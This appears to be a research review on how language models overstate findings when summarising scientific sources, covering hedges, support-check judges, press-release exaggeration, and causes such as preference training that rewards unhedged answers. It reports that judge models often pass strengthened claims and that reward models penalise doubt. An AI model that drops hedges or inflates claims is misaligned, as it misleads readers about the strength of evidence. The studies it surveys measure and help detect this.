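Well-placed hedges can make people much less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the effect of adding hedges to all the wrong AI messages and no others. People's acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones hardly changed. A real system can't identify in advance which of its statements are wrong. When the AI placed hedges according to its own uncertainty, some landed on correct messages and made people doubt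 those too. Drift removes the hedges in research abstracts, which are often better placed than the AI's because the researchers know where their data are weak.

General warnings seem less useful. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), telling people about the risks of using language models for health information lowered their trust in the models but did not significantly change their confidence in deciding when to use them, which stayed fairly high. Readers also can't tell from a notice at the bottom of the page which sentence to doubt.

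The usefulness argument assumes that an answer leaves people better off than no answer. Five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) show how this assumption can fail. Participants with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped answering "I don't know" and became more confident. Without a reward for accuracy, they were right only about a third as often as people who had no AI. Rewards made them rely on the advice less, but they still withheld judgement less often than people without it. Real systems are right far more often, so the experiments don't show how large the harm would be in practice. But when the evidence can't settle a question, as with many questions about health, a firm answer can still discourage people from withholding judgement.

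Readers could protect themselves by checking what chatbots tell them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs of checking in 368,644 real exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them. The ratio of checking to carrying on was only about 10% higher after answers that expressed uncertainty than after other answers. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another authority, though the detector for such phrases made many mistakes. Only 1.3% contained a web address. The data can't show whether hedges cause people to check, and they leave out any checking done outside the conversation.

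Marking uncertainty in more detail doesn't always lead to more checking. In the *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) experiment, showing uncertainty for individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often. Showing it for each relationship in the answer made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the AI's account of its uncertainty instead. A "Moderate" label beside a recommendation could likewise make readers less likely to open the studies, which would leave them more dependent on the label being right.

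## Do support checks notice a strengthened claim?

A grade beside a recommendation is useful only if someone can check it easily, and an ordinary support check is the obvious tool. If such checks already reject strengthened claims like "Evening walks make older adults sleep longer", measuring scope, certainty and causal strength separately adds little. If they usually accept them, a summary can score high on support and still drift a lot from the evidence.

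### Exact quotes that support only part of a claim

*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could support every claim in a clinical answer with a word-for-word quote. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from particular sections of four American guidelines, which covered high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. For each question, every model received the same retrieved sections and had to answer in two or three sentences, with a short quote for each claim.

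Each claim then went through three tests:

1. Does a citation cover the claim?
2. Does the quote appear in the cited section, allowing for formatting differences and ellipses?
3. Do the quotes support every point in the claim?

The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered the third question three times, and the majority verdict counted. Its input was only the question, the claim and the quotes. When a quote supported part of a claim but didn't mention the rest, the judge also looked for the missing evidence in the sections the model had read. The table shows the results for six of the models as percentages of all claims.

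| Model | Has an exact quote | Quotes fully support it | Full support after the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 gave exact quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% (about 43% in two repeat runs). In most of the other cases, it quoted too little. For example, one answer advised starting low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quote covered the aspirin and not the week. Counting evidence that the model had read but not quoted raised the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%.

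Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures into four types. An *unsupported addition* is a point that the quote doesn't mention, such as the twelfth week. The other three are forms of drift, in which the claim makes the same point as the quote but overstates it.

| Type of failure | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | All 14 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported addition | 347 | 118 | 2,725 |
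| Inflated strength ("may consider" becomes "should") | 40 | 33 | 293 |
| Inflated scope (a subgroup becomes everyone) | 9 | 9 | 115 |
| Association becomes cause | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Share of failures that are inflated | 54 of 401 (13%) | 44 of 162 (27%) | 420 of 3,145 (13%) |

Claude's share is lower mainly because it had so many additions. Inflated claims made up 8% of all Claude's claims with exact quotes and 7% of Gemini's.

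After the search for missing evidence, inflated claims made up a much larger share of the claims that still lacked full support. Claude had 98 such claims out of 658, and 54 of them were inflated. Gemini had 48, of which 44 were inflated. But the judge looked for further evidence only for additions, so some of the inflated claims may have matched stronger wording elsewhere in the guidelines and been faithful to the whole source.

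These results show that a language model can notice strengthened claims when its instructions describe them. Zhang and colleagues told the judge to look for dropped hedges and widened populations, which most support checks don't do. The pass mark also matters. A check that accepts partial support would have passed all 54 of Claude's inflated claims, because the judge classified every one as partially supported. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports a similar effect for citations, with the same outputs looking several times worse under a strict check than under a lenient one.

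The number of strengthened claims the judge missed is harder to estimate. Two of the researchers independently labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.85) and with the judge (0.86 and 0.81), and both accepted all 30 claims in the sample that the judge had passed. But a sample of 30 can't rule out that up to about 10% of the claims the judge passed were faulty, which would be about 24 of the 244 it passed for Claude.

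The researchers' labels also covered only the degree of support, not the type of failure, and the judges classified the failures differently. Which model inflated more claims therefore depends on the judge. DeepSeek found 54 inflated claims in Claude's answers and 44 in Gemini's, while GPT-5 mini found 37 and 56, and Grok 4.3 found 27 and 55.

The study has two other limits as evidence about drift. First, it compares claims with short quotes, and a check that reads the whole source has more text in which to find apparent support. Second, guidelines already contain recommendations, so a "should" in an answer often comes from a "should" in the source. The study therefore can't show whether a check would notice advice that a model had added to a research finding. If the quote contained no advice, the judge's rules would count the model's advice as an unsupported addition, not as inflation.

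### Tests that reword a summary

A more direct test is to change one thing in a summary and see whether the score changes. Most tests of this kind have used changes that preserve the meaning, to check whether the score stays the same.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, compared how corrections and harmless changes to summaries affect the scores of six metrics. For the corrections, they paired summaries containing known errors with minimally edited versions that fixed them. For the harmless changes, they had GPT-4 paraphrase or simplify the summaries. A good metric's score would rise after a correction and stay the same after a harmless change.

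QuestEval, which generates questions and compares the answers, gave scores that hardly changed after the corrections. SummaC, AlignScore and UniEval (which scores summaries by answering yes-or-no questions about them) were overly sensitive to harmless changes. Adding a sentence copied from the source to a faulty summary also raised its score on most of the metrics, often by as much as fixing the error did. Adding empty phrases could also raise some scores.

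The steadiest method was to ask GPT-4o mini for a score, but the model sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false statements, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases. With accurate articles, it rated an unsupported summary higher in 0.2% of cases. The effect is small and the model is old, but strengthened claims may pass a support check for the same reason. Many people believe that evening walks improve sleep, so a model might accept that claim even if the abstract is more cautious.

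In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) made the same harmless changes to summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. AlignScore was especially unstable on the court judgments, where paraphrasing lowered its average score from 0.52 to 0.38. MiniCheck's average barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85. If paraphrasing alone can lower a score by 0.14, it is hard to tell whether a similar drop after a "may" is removed reflects the stronger claim or just the change in wording.

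MiniCheck's score for the court summaries fell to 0.40 when GPT-4o reworded them with negatives that were meant to preserve the meaning. At least part of this drop was correct, because the rewording often reversed the meaning. One original stated that certain neural networks learn from observations, and the new version stated that they do not. An entailment model judged that 54% to 68% of the reworded sentences, depending on the dataset, contradicted the original summary.

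Neither study tested strengthened claims separately. Stability under harmless changes doesn't show that a check detects drift, because a check that passed every claim would be perfectly stable.

### Tests that change only a hedge or a quantifier

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, came closest to testing drift directly. They made small edits to scientific claims, either widening a claim's scope or strengthening the writer's commitment to it. Three people compared each original with its edited version without knowing which was which. The researchers kept only the 246 edits for which most of the three agreed that the edited version claimed more than the evidence allowed.

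Seven language models then graded each sentence on whether it went beyond its evidence. Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts, setting each model's cut-off so that no more than 10% of harmless edits changed its verdict. The examples in the table are invented.

| Edit | Example | Edits that changed the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger quantifier | "some older adults" becomes "most older adults" | 44.5% |
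| Wider subject | "sleep" becomes "health" | 44.5% |
| Condition removed | "over eight weeks" disappears | 37.9% |
| One result becomes a general fact | "slept longer" becomes "sleep longer" | 35.8% |
| Wider population | "adults over 65" becomes "adults" | 29.9% |
| Intensifier added | "longer" becomes "much longer" | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | "may lengthen" becomes "lengthens" | 21.0% |
| Harmless change | New format, style or word order | 5.5% |

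The judges detected a removed hedge about four times as often as a harmless change, but missed it in almost four out of five cases. On average, they detected wider claims more often than firmer ones (38% against 26%). However, they detected a removed condition, which counts as making a claim firmer, more often than a widened population.

These figures may understate how well the best current judges do, because all seven models tested were small or inexpensive. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict for 56% of the strengthening edits, while Llama 4 Scout did so for only 9%. But the models were specifically asked to judge whether a claim was too strong, so an ordinary support check without that instruction might do worse. The figure for each kind of strengthening edit comes from only 25 to 49 examples.

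One of the seven was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the main judge in the study of clinical quotes. Here it detected only 14% of the edits that made a claim firmer. It probably did better with the clinical answers, because its instructions described each kind of inflation and it had a quote for comparison. But the 14% result is a reason to doubt that it detected nearly all the inflated claims in that study.

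Comparing two texts directly seems to help models notice a strengthened claim. In the test by Belem and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini compared sentences side by side and recognised 91 of 100 deliberate increases in certainty. This test also used a different model and different edits, so the side-by-side format may not explain the whole difference in results.

A judge with access to the source can still miss a strengthened claim if it is looking for something else. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) studied the notes that AI assistants store about past conversations. In one example, the stored note dropped a user's "Rumor has it" and stated as fact that a colleague had become an administrator. Kwon showed two models the original text and the note and asked whether the note would mislead a later reader. Of 20 real notes labelled as misleading, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10. They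 often explained that a note preserved the "core fact". Haiku caught 92% of the misleading notes in a second set, which Kwon had written with unusual hedges and attributions. The samples are small, and not every misleading note had lost a hedge.

Kwon's own tool compares lists of hedges and similar words in the two texts. It caught 19 of the 20 misleading notes, though about a quarter of its warnings were false alarms. On the set with unusual phrases it caught only 58%, because no list can include every way of expressing doubt. In a dataset of news summaries, it also flagged 37.5% of the sentences that three annotators had all considered faultless. Some of those sentences had dropped phrases such as "according to the AP", which is reasonable in a news summary. Counting lost hedges can therefore find drift that a language model misses, but someone still has to decide which losses matter.

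### Whether checks notice added advice

None of these tests adds advice to a finding, and there seems to be no published test that does. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a pilot study of questions that the supplied text answers only in part, provides some indirect evidence. It used RAGAS, a standard tool for calculating a support score, on 20 answers. RAGAS counts advice as unsupported if the text doesn't contain it, so it should reject "Older adults should walk after dinner". But it also penalised simple arithmetic and the statement "I don't have that information", and it gave all 20 answers less than full marks, including five that the study's author had judged free of unsupported claims. A check this strict will catch added advice, but it also penalises nearly everything else, so a low score is very weak evidence that advice was added.

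Other checks, such as Xu and colleagues' audit of AI Overviews, discard advice before scoring it. Whether a support check detects advice may therefore depend more on what it counts as a claim than on how well it judges entailment.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could collect several hundred abstracts, write one faithful sentence about each, and make versions of that sentence that each change one thing. For the evening-walk study, the faithful sentence might be "Walking after dinner may be linked to longer sleep in older adults."

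| Change | New version |
| --- | --- |
| Harmless rewording | There may be a link between walking after dinner and longer sleep in older adults. |
| Invented detail | Walking after dinner may be linked to longer sleep in older adults in Norway. |
| Hedge | Walking after dinner is linked to longer sleep in older adults. |
| Quantifier | Walking after dinner may be linked to longer sleep in all older adults. |
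| Cause | Walking after dinner may lengthen sleep in older adults. |
| Advice | Older adults should walk after dinner, which may be linked to longer sleep. |

People who had read the abstract but didn't know how each version was made would first confirm that the reworded sentence was faithful and the others were not. Each support check would then score every version against the full abstract, with its pass mark set to fail at most 5% of the harmless rewordings.

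The most useful comparison would be between a check's detection rate for invented details and its rate for each kind of strengthened claim. Separate measures would add little if the check caught 90% of invented details and nearly as many dropped hedges and added recommendations. But if it caught only 20% of dropped hedges, its support score would be a poor measure of whether summaries preserve the source's level of certainty, even if it caught most added recommendations. With 300 abstracts, a detection rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

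The researchers should also place each altered sentence in a longer summary, because a check that scores the whole text at once may overlook a single fault. They should include some abstracts that already contain recommendations. Otherwise, a check that failed every sentence containing "should" would get a perfect score for detecting advice.

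## Do models overstate more than human writers?

Even a perfect test for strengthened claims would not show whether a model overstates more than the person who would otherwise have written the summary. People exaggerated research long before language models existed. Researchers have studied this exaggeration most closely in press releases, which many journalists rely on to cover new papers.

### Press releases and news stories

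In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues studied 462 press releases on health-related research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011. They compared the press releases with the original papers and with 668 news stories. Coders graded three kinds of claim in each set of texts. The examples in the table are invented.

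| Kind of claim | Grades, from weakest to strongest | Example of exaggeration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | None; implied; explicit, but not to the public; explicit, to the public | The paper gives no advice, but the press release tells older adults to walk after dinner. |
| Cause, in observational studies | No statement; no relationship; associated; linked; might cause; can cause; causes | "Is associated with longer sleep" becomes "can lengthen sleep". |
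| Relevance to people, in studies of animals, cells or simulations | Explicitly not human; implicitly human; explicitly human | Mice that ran in the evening slept longer, and the press release says that people do. |

A press release counted as exaggerated if its grade was higher than the paper's. For causal claims, the coders graded only the title and first two sentences of each press release and news story, so a caveat further down did not affect the grade.

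Two later studies used nearly the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) covers 534 press releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) covers 348 press releases from the same 20 universities, dating from 2014 and 2015.

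| Press releases | Kind of claim | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the press release did | News that exaggerated when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities, 2011 | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Universities, 2011 | Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Universities, 2011 | Relevance to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Journals, 2011 | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% |
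| Journals, 2011 | Cause | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Cause | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Universities, 2014–15 | Relevance to people | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The pattern is most consistent for causal claims. In all three studies, about four-fifths of news stories overstated causation when the press release had done so, compared with at most about a quarter when it hadn't. This suggests that journalists introduce less of the exaggeration than people often assume, but it doesn't prove that the press releases were responsible, because a scientist might make the same exaggerated claim to a press officer and to a reporter.

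The results for advice are much less reliable. In the later university sample, news stories were no more likely to exaggerate advice when the press release had done so. Bratton and colleagues think the coding partly explains this. If a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a press officer might sensibly warn readers not to eat too much, but the coders would have to count the warning as exaggerated advice if the paper didn't include it. Advice written for doctors may also need rewording for patients.

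The 40% figure for advice covers only the 213 press releases where the paper, the press release or a news story contained some advice. Of all 462 press releases, 85 (18%) exaggerated advice. That is still well above the 0.5% to 5% of summaries in which the older models tested by Peters and Chin-Yee added advice. The comparison is rough, because press officers have a different job and the scale used for press releases also counts implied advice. But it gives no reason to think that a model asked for a summary adds advice more often than someone promoting the research.

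Some exaggeration by human writers has causes that don't apply to models. The share of university press releases that made animal research sound like research on humans fell from 36% to 21% between the two samples. In that time, most of the universities had promised to be open about their animal research. Bratton and colleagues think press officers had sometimes described animal studies in human terms to avoid revealing that their university had animal facilities.

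There is only weak evidence that exaggeration helps press releases get into the news, which is a more obvious motive for it. In the 2011 university sample, exaggerated press releases received coverage about seven percentage points more often than others for each kind of claim. These differences could be due to chance, though the confidence intervals also allow for a gain of 20 points or more. A Dutch study cited by Bratton and colleagues, however, found that exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

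Caveats don't seem to deter journalists either. Only about one in seven of the relevant press releases included a caveat, such as one release's note that people with high vitamin D levels might simply be healthier in general. When a press release had a caveat, the odds that a news story did too were nearly ten times as high, and Sumner and colleagues found no evidence that including one reduced coverage.

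Press officers may also have improved. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, counted only "can cause" and outright causal claims as overstatements. They used this stricter definition because readers don't consistently rank weaker phrases such as "linked to" and "might cause". By this definition, 28% of press releases on observational studies overstated causation in early 2014. A year later, just after the first study had appeared, 13% did. The coders didn't know which year each text came from. Publicity about the first study may have made press officers more careful, but 2014 may have been an unusually bad year, since the rate in 2011 was 19%.

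Over the same period, the share of news stories that overstated the cause fell from 30% to 20%, a drop that could be due to chance. It is also about what we would expect if the press releases were influencing the news. Suppose 70% of stories overstate the cause when the press release does, and 15% do otherwise:

- 2014: 0.70 × 28% + 0.15 × 72% ≈ 30%
- 2015: 0.70 × 13% + 0.15 × 87% ≈ 22%

So halving the overstatement in press releases would reduce it in the news by only about a quarter.

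All these figures use the paper as the standard, but papers overstate too. About 40% of the 168 observational papers in the 2020 study already made causal claims. Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, judged the wording against the strength of the evidence instead. They examined the 50 health studies shared most on social media in 2015 and 64 news articles about them. Reviewers thought the causal language was too strong in 34% of the studies and 48% of the news articles. Bold claims may attract more shares, so these rates are probably higher than in health research generally.

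### Guideline panels and researchers

Experts who have no news story to promote also use firmer wording than their sources. In *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, Wang, Wei and Labrecque (2026) sampled 300 statements about non-drug treatment from four sets of diabetes guidelines. Of these, 114 made a causal claim. The researchers used a scale of causal strength to compare each claim with the most relevant sentence in every study it cited.

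In 31 of 114 cases (27%), the guideline made a stronger claim than the sentence from any study it cited. The figure rose to 47% when a study counted as support only if it was also about the same thing as the claim. For example, guidelines set a target of losing 5% to 7% of body weight, while the original studies reported only that losing weight helped prevent diabetes.

Other jumps seem justified. One guideline said a randomised trial had found increases in the number of people who quit smoking when diabetes clinics offered help. The trial's researchers had written only that the programme "was associated with" more people quitting. A randomised trial can support a causal claim, so the guideline's stronger wording may be more accurate. A panel can also combine several modest studies into a firmer conclusion, which might explain about a quarter of the jumps. Wang and colleagues therefore don't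 treat every jump as a mistake, but they want panels to explain their reasoning.

The researchers also compared recommendations with the statements around them. Of 83 recommendations, 29 (35%) depended on a stronger causal claim than any of the rated statements around them made. But the researchers rated only 300 of the 1,175 eligible statements, so some of these recommendations may have had better support in a statement they didn't rate.

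Researchers often generalise further than their samples seem to allow. *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research* (Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, 2024) examined all 533 prospective studies that four leading medical journals published between January 2022 and May 2023. In 52.5% of them, at least one conclusion or recommendation went beyond the countries where the participants lived. Studies with broad conclusions didn't have larger or more international samples than the others. Of the 335 articles that acknowledged limits on how far their results applied, 175 still made a generalised claim.

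This standard was strict, because one broad sentence anywhere in an article was enough for the article to count as overgeneralizing, even if the sentence included "may". Many medical findings also hold in more than one country, and researchers may have good but unstated reasons for thinking so.

Drawing on existing findings in cognitive science, Peters, Krauss and Braganza suggest in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists generalise automatically, often without meaning to, and don't first check whether the evidence is sufficient. The review of medical journals fits their account, but it also suggests that editors can restrain the habit. Generic statements appeared in the reported results of 77% of articles in *The Lancet* but only 12% in *JAMA*, which tells its authors to avoid overgeneralising. The journals differ in other ways, so the instruction may not fully explain the gap.

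### Two comparisons with models

Two studies compared models' output with published human writing, and the models did worse in both. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in expert summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*. When Belem and colleagues had models rewrite findings as news, the certainty changed in 44% to 75% of cases, compared with 24% in published news stories.

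*Journal Watch* writers are a demanding comparison because they have little reason to make a study sound exciting. The prompts didn't assign the models a role, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a model told to write as an expert or a press officer might generalise more or less often.

Experts often generalised too. In the review of medical journals, 55% of 143 *Journal Watch* summaries contained a generalised claim, about the same share as in the articles. If the experts in the comparison with models had a similar rate, nearly five times the odds would mean a rate of about 86% for the models. Models would then produce generalised summaries about one and a half times as often as experts, which is a large difference but not a fivefold one.

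The comparison with news stories is weaker because each model rewrote a single sentence, while a journalist writing a whole story could put a caveat in the next sentence. Editors have usually also checked published stories, but the models' rewrites were first drafts.

Neither study includes press officers, who probably have more reason to exaggerate than either group, so it is unclear whether a university that replaced its press officers with a model would get more exaggeration or less. SciPak, the press team at the journal *Science*, spent a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could do its work. Eisenstadt (2025), in *Can ChatGPT help science writers*, reports that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards". But the test was about following the team's writing style, which is not the same as avoiding overstatement. Eisenstadt, who led the test, is also one of the team's senior writers,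 according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*.

The experiment on generics by Peters and colleagues gave people and models the same task of choosing the best of four ways to report a finding. ChatGPT-5 most often chose the plain generic, which few people chose. DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" in 56% of its runs, close to the 64% of people who did. On this question, the two models differed from each other about as much as ChatGPT-5 differed from people. Choosing a sentence is easier than writing one, so a model that chooses cautious wording in this task may still not use it in a summary.

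### What a fair comparison would need

To compare people and models fairly, researchers would have to give them the same papers, instructions, intended readers and word limit. The papers should be newer than the models' training data, so that the models can't repeat press coverage they learned in training. The human writers would have to work without AI, and either every text should go through the same editor or none should be edited.

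Each writer should do at least two assignments, such as a summary for doctors and a press release meant to attract journalists. Otherwise, the results could not separate the effect of the writer from that of the job. Here are some invented results, showing the share of texts with at least one strengthened claim:

| Writer | Summary for doctors | Press release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press officers | 15% | 35% |
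| Models | 20% | 40% |

In this example, the assignment affects overstatement much more than the writer does. Someone who compared the models' press releases with the press officers' summaries would find a 25-point gap and might attribute all of it to the models. With 300 texts in each group, the five-point gap between press officers and models would be within the margin of error, which is about eight points for press releases.

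Coders should not know whether a person or a model wrote each text. Models have a recognisable style, so showing coders single claims instead of whole summaries would help hide the source. Coders should grade scope, certainty, cause and advice separately, and record weakened claims as well as strengthened ones. Human writers make both kinds of change in the press releases collected by Wright and Augenstein.

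Belem and colleagues suggest a similar test for repeated rewriting, in which people would paraphrase one another's sentences under fixed instructions. Some would be told to preserve only the meaning, and others to preserve the certainty as well. This would show whether a "may" disappears as people rewrite a sentence, as it did when models repeatedly paraphrased X-ray reports.

An easier first step would be to reuse existing texts. Liu and colleagues have 120 summaries that people wrote without AI help, along with models' summaries of the same kinds of material. Other researchers could take the summaries of research papers from both groups and grade them for drift. There are too few of these to detect a small difference between people and models, but they might reveal a large one.

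## Why models strengthen claims, and whether instructions stop it

Researchers have suggested several reasons why models overstate findings, including the style of science journalism, the way companies train chatbots and the need to save words. Hardly anyone has tested these causes on summaries. Belem and colleagues examined three of them in sentences that models had rewritten. The evidence for the rest comes mostly from other tasks, such as question answering, where a model often has no source wording to preserve.

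### Compression, genre and prior belief

A summary has to leave something out, and removing a qualifier rarely spoils the grammar or changes the topic. If a model has to halve the sentence "In 240 older adults, walking after dinner may have been linked to longer sleep", it will probably keep the walking and the sleep, and drop the number of people, their age or the "may".

Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites tend to sound more certain. In a regression that held length, closeness of meaning and the choice of model constant, asking for a news story still made increases in certainty more common, so shortening is only part of the explanation. Many hedges also take up little space. For example, "may be linked" is only one word longer than "is linked".

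Genre may also lead models to strengthen claims, since a request for a news story makes phrases from science journalism more likely. But the models also raised certainty in plain paraphrases, and their news rewrites changed certainty more often than published news stories did, so they weren't simply reproducing the average news story.

The third possibility is that a model strengthens claims that its training has already made plausible. It might then be more likely to write a firm sentence about evening walks than a tentative one, whatever the abstract contains. To test this, Belem and colleagues asked models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim, then compared the answers with the changes in certainty. The correlation was only about −0.1, so a model's agreement with a claim barely predicted whether it would strengthen it.

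Models may still be more likely to change the certainty of claims that resemble their training data. Belem and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why models changed the certainty of X-ray sentences less often than that of scientific findings, but they did not test it. A general claim about the world may resemble more sentences in the training data than an observation about one patient's lungs does. However, in the experiment with mustard gas and bowling balls by Mo and colleagues, models mostly followed the trial reports even when these conflicted with common knowledge, which suggests that prior knowledge doesn't usually override an explicit source.

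### Extra training on scientific papers

If models absorb the tone of the text they learn from, more training on one genre should change how sure they sound. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared seven science models with the general models they were fine-tuned from. *Fine-tuning* means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of texts.

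Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 topics, from engineering to philosophy, and then listed references. The prompts included no source text. The researchers measured how sure the paragraphs sounded with Pei and Jurgens's estimator, which scores sentences from 1 to 6. They measured internal confidence by the probability the model assigned to the words it generated. The percentages below are converted from the reported average logarithms.

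| General model → science model | Change in how sure the text sounds | Typical probability of each word or part of a word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | +0.056 | 85% → 80% |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | +0.009 | 81% → 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | +0.006 | 70% → 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM 7B | −0.035 | 89% → 84% |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM 14B | −0.016 | 89% → 90% |
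| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | +0.062 | 91% → 87% |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | +0.020 | 86% → 90% |

Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that science models are less confident internally but more assertive in their language. That is true of the two groups overall, but only three of the seven pairs show both changes. The difference in wording is also tiny, with group medians of 4.837 and 4.869 on the six-point scale. Belem and colleagues found that estimators of this kind often miss increases in certainty.

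The science models were also less accurate. Survey papers on each topic supported slightly fewer of their claims (a median of 63% against 67%), and the models invented more references. The researchers offer several explanations, including *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a model had already learned.

They suggest that the wording is assertive because the models learned the confident style of scientific papers without the knowledge behind it. But hedging is also a convention of academic writing, as Belem and colleagues point out, so the same theory could have explained the opposite result. The developers used different data and methods for each science model, and nobody has validated the certainty scores as a measure of overclaiming. The study is therefore weak evidence that training on scientific text makes models overstate findings, and it doesn't show what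 they would do when given an abstract.

### Rewards for decisive answers

The most popular explanation is preference training. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developer trains a *reward model* to predict these choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters tend to choose "Walking improves sleep" over "Walking may improve sleep", the chatbot will gradually use fewer hedges.

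*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one because the confident answer seems more complete. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but earlier results support it.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared models at different stages of training. Before preference training, the models used more expressions of doubt than of certainty when they answered questions. Afterwards, the pattern was reversed. The researchers also gave a reward model the same kinds of answer in three styles:

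| Style | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| With an expression of certainty, such as "I'm sure" | 0.82 |
| With an expression of doubt, such as "I think" | −1.86 |

The plain statement scored highest, well above the emphatic one. Zhou and colleagues likewise found a bias against doubt in the human ratings, but none in favour of certainty. A model trained on such rewards is likely to drop "may" without adding "definitely", and dropping a hedge is one of the most common forms of drift.

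Newer reward models have the same bias that Leng and colleagues described in 2024. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on four sets of questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the models scored a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong answer in only 2% to 38% of comparisons. Even when the hedged answer was right and the unhedged one wrong, they scored the right answer higher only 31% to 57% of the time. The one exception to the general pattern was a reward model that usually scored hedged wrong answers higher on one of the other sets.

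Features other than hedges can also distort a reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose answers with lists and headings 89.5% of the time, and that their preferences about vagueness and jargon often differed from people's. The mismatch on vagueness may matter for scope, because vague claims are often broad.

Preference training can also make models hedge more. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5 7B, a model that answers questions about images, used "appears to be" about twice as often and "seems to be" about four times as often after training on pairs that a language model had rated. A larger share of its answers also contained at least one hedge. Whether preference training makes a model sound more or less sure seems to depend on what the raters reward.

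This may help to explain why Claude models stayed closest to the original abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, although Anthropic also trains its models on preferences. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training for helpfulness made newer models generalise more. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, then a research preview, did better than most of the other new models. But one model is too little evidence that preview status was the reason, and OpenAI may well have already given ChatGPT-4.5 preference training.

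None of these experiments asked a model to preserve the wording of a source. Summarising an abstract differs from answering a question from memory because the abstract already contains the right level of certainty. Belem and colleagues list preference training as a possible cause of their results but did not test it.

### Questions that ask for a cause

People sometimes ask models for explanations that the evidence can't support. A fitness tracker can record that someone slept badly, but not that they were worried about an exam. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to explain such records and measured how often the explanations went beyond the data.

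The data came from three projects that had followed American college students through their phones, fitness trackers and questionnaires. The researchers picked 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low for that student. For each day, they prepared three versions of the evidence:

- **Basic:** activity, sleep and mood over three days.
- **Fuller:** the basic data plus signals such as phone use and conversation.
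- **Fullest:** all of that plus context such as location, term dates or, in one project, the student's classes and deadlines.

Three small models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-5 nano, explained every version under two prompts, which made 14,922 explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes-or-no questions about each one. For example, did it name a cause that the data didn't support, or treat missing data as a sign that nothing had happened? The score is simply the share of questions answered "yes":

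overreach score = problems found ÷ 16

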